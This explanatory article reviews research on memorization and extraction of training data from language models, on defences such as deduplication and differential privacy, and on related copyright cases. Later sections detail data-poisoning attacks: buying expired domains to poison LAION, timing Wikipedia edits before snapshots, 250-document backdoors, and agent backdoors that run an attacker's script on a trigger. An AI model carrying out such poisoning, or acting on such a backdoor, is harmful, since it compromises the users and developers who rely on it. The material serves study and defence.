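The settings differed from model to model, so the table is not a ranking. Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 at first refused. GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter, so the result does not show whether it had memorized the rest. Ahmed and colleagues recovered nearly all of four books from Claude, two of them still in copyright. Although they mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorized, most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

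Carlini and Charrington contrast models that outsiders can query with models they can inspect, and a company chooses between the two when it decides how to release a model. A company that keeps its model behind an interface can refuse requests, scan answers before sending them, limit their length, log who asks for what, and close the account of someone who requests a book page by page. It can also withdraw the model. Google's interface sometimes sent Ahmed and colleagues an empty answer with a notice about reciting copyrighted material. By late November 2025, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its app. Ahmed and colleagues had told the companies of their findings in September, and 90 days later their method still worked on some of the systems.

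Anyone who downloads Llama can run it without Meta's filters or logs, read the exact probability of every token, and keep the file if Meta stops offering it. Users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from the model-sharing site Hugging Face 105,029 times in May 2025. Offering a model only through an interface controls access to it, but the memorized text remains in the weights, and anyone who steals the weights gets the text too. Some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models by training them further on the customers' own data, and Cooper notes that researchers have recovered *New York Times* passages from ChatGPT after fine-tuning it.

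Filters that look for exact copies can miss near-copies. If a filter blocks any answer that shares 50 consecutive tokens with a protected book, an answer that differs from the book in one token out of every 40 will pass, although 97.5% of it is identical. Such differences can arise unintentionally. Llama's reproduction of *Harry Potter* differed from the original mostly in spacing, capital letters and the choice between "Mum" and "Mom". A looser filter would catch more near-copies but also block more legitimate quotations. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, still reproduced Bible verses and part of a Barack Obama speech that one of the test books quotes.

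### Removing duplicates

A developer can instead try to prevent memorization during training. Since models memorize repeated text more often, the easiest measure is deduplication. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, from the episode's list, found a 61-word sentence that occurred more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models trained on such data copied more than 1% of their unprompted output word for word from the training data. Models trained on deduplicated data emitted memorized text about ten times less often. Unusually for a privacy measure, deduplication also improved training, since the models needed fewer steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

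Deduplication had a much weaker effect on small diffusion models. Removing 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, or 11% of the set, reduced the number of recovered pictures by only 23%. The researchers expected a larger effect for models such as Stable Diffusion, where copying depended more strongly on duplicates.

Deduplication cannot protect a passage that a model memorizes after a single appearance, and it depends on recognizing what counts as a repeat. Carlini points out that a sentence may occur only once in its exact form but have a million almost identical versions. Similarly, a developer can delete all but one copy of a popular novel and still leave its best-known passages in reviews, essays and lists of quotations.

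### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that does not depend on finding duplicates or predicting attacks. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one example. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Including any one example can raise the probability of any result to at most $e^\varepsilon$ times what it would be otherwise, plus a tiny allowance $\delta$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives a stricter guarantee.

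Suppose a secret ten-digit number appears in a single training example. A model trained without that example might produce the number by luck once in 10 billion attempts. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, training on the example can raise this chance to at most 8.5 in 10 billion, which is the original chance multiplied by $e^2$ (about 7.4), plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 50$, the multiplier is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, which puts the limit far above 1. The formula then does not rule out the model revealing the secret every time, although the model may leak much less in practice.

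The usual method, DP-SGD, changes how the training program uses gradients. At each step, the program computes a separate gradient for every example, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, adds them up, and adds random noise. Shortening limits what one example can contribute, and the noise hides what remains. When the researchers who attacked the CIFAR-10 diffusion models in 2023 tried this as a defence, training consistently diverged, failing to settle on a working model, even with a privacy budget of around 50. Either shortening the gradients or adding noise was enough on its own to make training fail.

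Private training of language models had advanced considerably by 2025. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a Google model with 1 billion weights from scratch, using the values in the example above, $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. They used about 518,000 text sequences in each training step because adding examples increases their combined signal but not the noise. Google Research acknowledged that private training is less stable and needs far more computation.

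Sinha and colleagues prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and detected no memorization, even when they accepted continuations that differed by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model, trained without this protection, had memorized a detectable amount. The protection also made the model less useful. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 40% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6% for GPT-2. Sinha and colleagues estimated that private models were about five years behind non-private ones.

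The guarantee also covers only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and VaultGemma's training could include the same document up to seven times. If the secret number appeared in seven sequences, the general rule for groups of examples would multiply the budget by seven, to 14, and raise the limit on the chance of revealing the number from 8.5 in 10 billion to about 1 in 7,000. For a number that appears in hundreds of sequences, the guarantee is practically meaningless. Differential privacy therefore works best when combined with deduplication.

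Rare facts present the opposite difficulty, because the method treats a little-known scientific result like a private address. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked each claim against the real article. The real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. They also supported 39.1% of GPT-2's claims, although they did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

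Ramesh and colleagues also taught GPT-2 invented facts. Without privacy protection, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With a privacy budget of 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with a budget of 13 or less, it learned nothing even at 60. This was a small experiment, and the same budget impairs learning less when there is far more data. VaultGemma had clearly learned something about recent AI products, scoring 43.2% on them to GPT-2's 27.7%. But the private models tended to make false statements where they lacked knowledge instead of omitting the information, which matters in medicine, where the case for privacy is strongest.

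Much of the work in 2026 protects only the last stages of training. Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presented a way for companies to fine-tune models privately on their own documents. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reported results comparable to ordinary training while protecting the preference data used to shape a model's answers. Protecting only fine-tuning also reduces accuracy less. In Ramesh and colleagues' tests, a privacy budget of 8 lowered a fine-tuned model's score on the science articles from 56.1% to 53.5%. Private fine-tuning may be enough for a hospital that adds its own records to an existing model, but it doesn't protect personal information that the model memorized earlier. Sinha and colleagues warned that calling such a model "private" can give a false sense of security.

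### Does a model contain copies?

Lawyers on both sides of copyright cases cite Carlini's papers, and in a 2025 post he explained how little the papers can settle. He and his co-authors looked for personal information, not art or literature. They tried to provoke the worst case and reported minimum counts. Their results show that a model can reproduce its training data, but not how often it copies creative work or whether it has copied a particular plaintiff's work.

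Engineers also disagree about how to describe memorization. Cooper and colleagues hold that text a model can reproduce must be encoded in its weights, and that the model may therefore be a copy in the legal sense. Sinha and colleagues, writing for Google, say that a model memorizes attributes of its training data and is in some cases "statistically able to generate" that data, but they decline to say that the model "contains" it.

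Model weights, like a compressed file, cannot be read as text without a program to decode them. It is more useful to ask how much of the text the prompt supplies than whether the weights are readable. A six-token prompt cannot contain a 304-page novel, so nearly all of the *Harry Potter* text that Llama produced must have come from its weights, and the word "attributes" understates what they contain. The same model reproduced almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, so "copy" would be equally misleading for that book.

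In November 2025, two European courts differed on whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store them. The court later allowed Getty to appeal on this point. A week after the London ruling, a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case brought by a German music rights society, that song lyrics could infringe copyright both when memorized in the model and when reproduced in its output. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

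The cases differed in their facts as well as in the law. In the Munich case, simple prompts had produced the lyrics, whereas Carlini noted that his team had found no Getty pictures among those it extracted from Stable Diffusion. The judges in the first two American decisions found that training can be fair use, within limits, and remarked that the authors who sued had not shown substantial copying in the output.

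Cooper wrote the September 2026 paper after people involved in lawsuits asked about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. That figure included any run of five matching words, so a phrase like "two cups on the table" could match by chance. It also pooled matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. In a control experiment, a model fine-tuned only on invented stories still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of up to about 460 words, are real copying, but does not accept that the 85–90% figure measures memorization. Courts separately consider harm to the market, and scattered fragments would not replace the book for a reader.

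Cooper doubts that the status of the weights will matter much in court. If it does, developers of downloadable models have the most to lose, because every download could count as distributing a copy of each memorized book. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work, and a court could order the model destroyed. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones. They also hesitate to recommend a blanket exemption, because it would protect developers who knowingly increased the risk, for example by training on extra copies of particular books.

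## Poisoning a training dataset taken from the web

In a targeted attack, the attacker plants or alters training examples to make the model give one specific input a chosen wrong label. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to give that label to any input containing a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, and to behave normally otherwise. Some attackers may only want to make the model worse, for instance by getting it to answer questions on some subject with nonsense.

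Poisoning is worth worrying about if a tiny share of bad data is enough to affect a model, an outsider can get that share into a real dataset, and nobody will notice. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that hundreds of earlier papers assumed an attacker who could already change the training data. Their paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, which is on the episode's list, examined whether an attacker could do this in practice.

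### Three pictures in three million

Carlini and Terzis (2021) supplied the evidence for the first claim in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They attacked models like CLIP, which learn from captioned pictures on the web. These models have one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a text. Training makes the lists for a picture and its caption more similar, and the lists for mismatched pairs less similar. To classify a new picture, the user compares its list with those for texts such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest.

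For a targeted attack, Carlini and Terzis paired one picture with several captions about something else, such as basketball. Training can fit a false pair by moving the picture's numbers towards the caption's or the caption's towards the picture's, but only the first change helps the attacker. Using many different captions makes the first change easier, because the network can then move the numbers for one picture instead of those for many captions.

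In a dataset of 3 million pictures, three false picture-caption pairs made the model give the targeted picture the chosen label, out of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. The backdoor used 300 different pictures (0.01% of the data), all with the same checkerboard patch and captioned with the target label. The patch covered about 0.5% of each picture, and the backdoor worked about half the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not measurably fall. Comparable attacks on classifiers trained with labelled data had needed about 1% of the data.

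The patch largely overrode the rest of the picture. On a scale where identical lists of numbers score 1, the lists for two unrelated pictures typically scored 0.1, but those for two pictures with the patch scored 0.78. A later survey, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), concluded that defences must therefore examine these lists as well as the labels.

### Buying part of a dataset

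LAION-400M, a widely used dataset for training image models, is a list of 408 million web addresses of pictures, with a caption for each. Its maintainers don't distribute the pictures. Datasets often take this form because storing the pictures would be expensive and could raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the pictures from the listed addresses, perhaps years later, and gets whatever is there by then.

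Carlini and colleagues exploited this gap in an attack they called split-view poisoning. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve any picture at every address on that domain, while the captions in the list stay the same. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M. The paper first appeared in February 2023, but these figures come from a later version, which uses domain prices from July of that year.

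Older datasets contain more lapsed domains, but even new ones are vulnerable. When COYO-700M came out in August 2022, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses.

The attack only affects people who download the pictures after an attacker buys the domains. To find out whether people were still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted a download only when one IP address requested at least 90% of the pictures they controlled in a dataset and made few unrelated requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They poisoned none, and their servers returned a "not found" error for every picture requested. In a workshop talk, *Practical poisoning of machine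 learning models*, Carlini called the attack "trivial".

Controlling pictures helps an attacker only if their captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for suitable captions among the pictures an attacker could buy for $1,000, replaced 1,000 of those pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, and trained a model on it. The attack changed the label of the targeted picture 60% of the time. In another test with 1,000 pictures, they made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

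0.01% of 408 million is 40,800 pictures, about 41 times as many as the simulation used. But $60 buys the cheapest pictures, whatever their captions, so it would not necessarily buy 41 successful attacks. The 60% is also a rough estimate, because it comes from a single training run of an expensive model. Still, the test shows that poisoning can work when the attacker cannot write the captions and the dataset is over 100 times larger than the one Carlini and Terzis used.

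### An edit that lasts an hour

Developers train models on scheduled snapshots of Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before then keeps the bad edit even after the live page is fixed. An attacker can exploit this by editing a page just before the snapshot, which Carlini and colleagues called frontrunning.

The attacker has to know when the snapshot program will copy a given article. For English Wikipedia, the program started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day, working through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. If it copied an article five hours after one start, it would copy that article about five hours after the next. Most predictions based on this pattern were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

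Carlini and colleagues measured how long Wikipedia editors took to undo bad edits, using 18 months of public records rather than making edits themselves. About 32% of the corrections took more than an hour. Allowing for errors in the timing, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They acknowledged that Wikipedia would block anyone who edited on that scale. But a single well-timed edit also has, on average, a 6.5% chance of ending up in the snapshot, and an attacker who wants to alter only a few articles can try again. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

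### Checking what arrives

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had already used the expired-domain attack on LAION-400M by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found no signs of the attack. But about 183 million pictures had changed since the dataset's release, nearly all of them presumably for innocent reasons, and the team inspected only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved. The search could easily have missed a thousand malicious pictures, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone has tried the attack, though it supports the claim that nobody would notice.

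The maintainer computes a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and publishes it with the list. The user's download program automatically computes the hash again and discards any picture that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning, but it doesn't catch poison that was already in the pictures when the maintainer made the list.

The drawback of checking hashes is that websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, which changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues tested this on Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million pictures. About 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A strict check would have thrown away 62% of the surviving pictures to guard against an attack that may need only a few hundred. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more pictures, but an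 attacker can construct a malicious picture that passes the looser test, using methods similar to those for making adversarial examples.

The maintainers of four LAION datasets, including LAION-400M, and two versions of Conceptual Captions now publish hashes of the images. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared did not include hashes.

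For Wikipedia, they proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them from a briefly visible edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Giving editors a day instead of five minutes to make corrections would raise the share of bad edits they catch from 50% to 90%. Both measures depend on an editor recognizing the edit as malicious. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

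### Does more data dilute the poison?

If an attack needs a fixed percentage of the training data, larger datasets are harder to poison, because 0.1% of a trillion words is far more than most attackers could plant. Carlini and Terzis had already found signs that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the percentage. Their backdoor worked equally well with 300 poisoned pictures whether the dataset had 50,000 pictures or 3 million. With 75 poisoned pictures, it weakened once the dataset grew beyond a million pictures.

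Souly, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), using language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text, as developers usually do.

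The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In those tests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

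Part of the reason may be that clean text never contains the trigger, so it gives the model few examples that contradict the poison. Larger models also learn more from each example. The objection that clean data would dilute the poison therefore fails for this kind of attack, and a larger dataset may even help the attacker by offering more places to plant the same 250 documents.

Differential privacy offers some resistance to poisoning, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) noted, but its guarantee weakens with every poisoned example added. At VaultGemma's privacy budget, the guarantee would be practically meaningless against 250 poisoned documents.

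An attacker still has to get the documents past the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a malicious comment under a web page would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. They simulated the attack without posting anything online, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text. Of those, 5.5% passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of 0.13% per page. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible for a program that posts comments automatically, if websites don't block it.

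### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoors would survive in a finished chatbot. After pretraining a model on web text, developers train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the study did not put its pretrained models through a realistic version of this stage. When the team continued training a different model on clean text alone, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, and they could not explain this effect. They also tested only simple behaviours.

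Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect of a different kind of poison. They trained models on data in which 0.1% of the text was planted to favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. This raised a 1.3-billion-weight model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, and fine-tuning reduced the increase to 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the effect.

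In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported the opposite trend in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They studied agents, here language models that run commands on the user's computer. Their poison taught the model to download and run a script from the attacker's website whenever it encountered a trigger. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison, then turned them into agents using only clean data.

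The table shows how often the finished agents issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on that company's computers. The other was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it.

| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
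| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the percentages look high. An agent with an 8% chance of issuing the command on each attempt would have about a 93% chance of issuing it at least once. The measure is still reasonable for an agent that encounters the same file path all day, since the attacker needs only one success. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts and performed as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks, so routine testing would probably not reveal the backdoor.

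The most effective poison was ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update, that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact. Poison written as sample conversations reached only 3.2% with the file path in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training replaces patterns of conversation but does not correct false facts. This could also help explain why Graf and colleagues found a different trend, since clean text contains a great deal about Boeing and Airbus but nothing about what an invented trigger should do. The two studies also measured different behaviour, so neither settles how poisoning will affect much larger models.

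The agent attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it used about 500,000. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the rare string produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for a similar model at 0.1%. This result is from a single training run, but it suggests that 250 documents are not enough for every kind of backdoor. At the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try posting comments on nearly 400 million pages to place 500,000 documents.

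Filters would have to catch nearly all the poison, so Hu and colleagues recommend also checking what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command before it can cause harm, and a separate program can block the command or ask the user to approve it. Attackers can also bypass the web. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security post from November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

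People are already trying to mislead AI systems by planting false text. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) described a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to the idea, and reported that such campaigns once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The summary may have repeated a false page retrieved during the search, so this isn't a confirmed case of training-data poisoning.

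### Altering one's own photographs

Some people have tried to use poisoning to protect themselves. Fawkes, a free program with more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021, makes small changes to a person's photographs before they go online. If a company collects the altered photographs to build a facial recognition system, the system should learn the wrong features for that person and so fail to recognize the person in an ordinary photograph taken by a stranger or a security camera. LowKey works in much the same way.

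Both programs worked against at least one recognition model. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested them on photographs of 530 celebrities. WebFace, an existing model, made errors 55% to 77% of the time when identifying people who had altered all their online pictures, and 8% of the time for everyone else.

But the user has to choose the alteration before posting a photograph and cannot change it once a company has copied the file. The company can choose its training method later, which gives it the advantage that usually belongs to an attacker who knows the defence. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the public programs on other people's photographs and trained a recognition system to treat the altered and original versions alike. The system's error rate was then no higher for people who used the programs than for anyone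 else. The researchers also trained a detector that found altered photographs with 99.8% precision, so using the programs could draw attention to a person.

A company can also wait for better technology. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered ordinary pictures to fool leading image classifiers of 2015, and the alterations had almost no effect on later classifiers. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, fooled only one of the face recognition models they tested, WebFace, which it was designed to target. An improved version from April 2021 fooled several others but not MagFace, which had come out the month before and was not designed to resist it. LowKey fooled MagFace but not a version of CLIP adapted to faces. Updating the program does not restore the protection. When half of a person's photographs carried the original Fawkes alteration and half the improved one, a system that the improved version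 alone could defeat completely was wrong only 6% of the time.

Even a perfect alteration would come too late for most people, because a single unaltered photograph online greatly reduced the protection, and a company could train only on pictures from before these programs existed. The experiments used tidy photographs and one protected person at a time, which may have made recognition easier than in practice. But a user counted as protected whenever the system's first guess was wrong, although police might be content with a list of 50 candidates that includes the right person. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also worried that the programs could harm people by encouraging them to post photographs they would otherwise have kept private. They concluded that people need laws restricting facial recognition, since they can't rely on today's alterations to defeat systems that companies build later.
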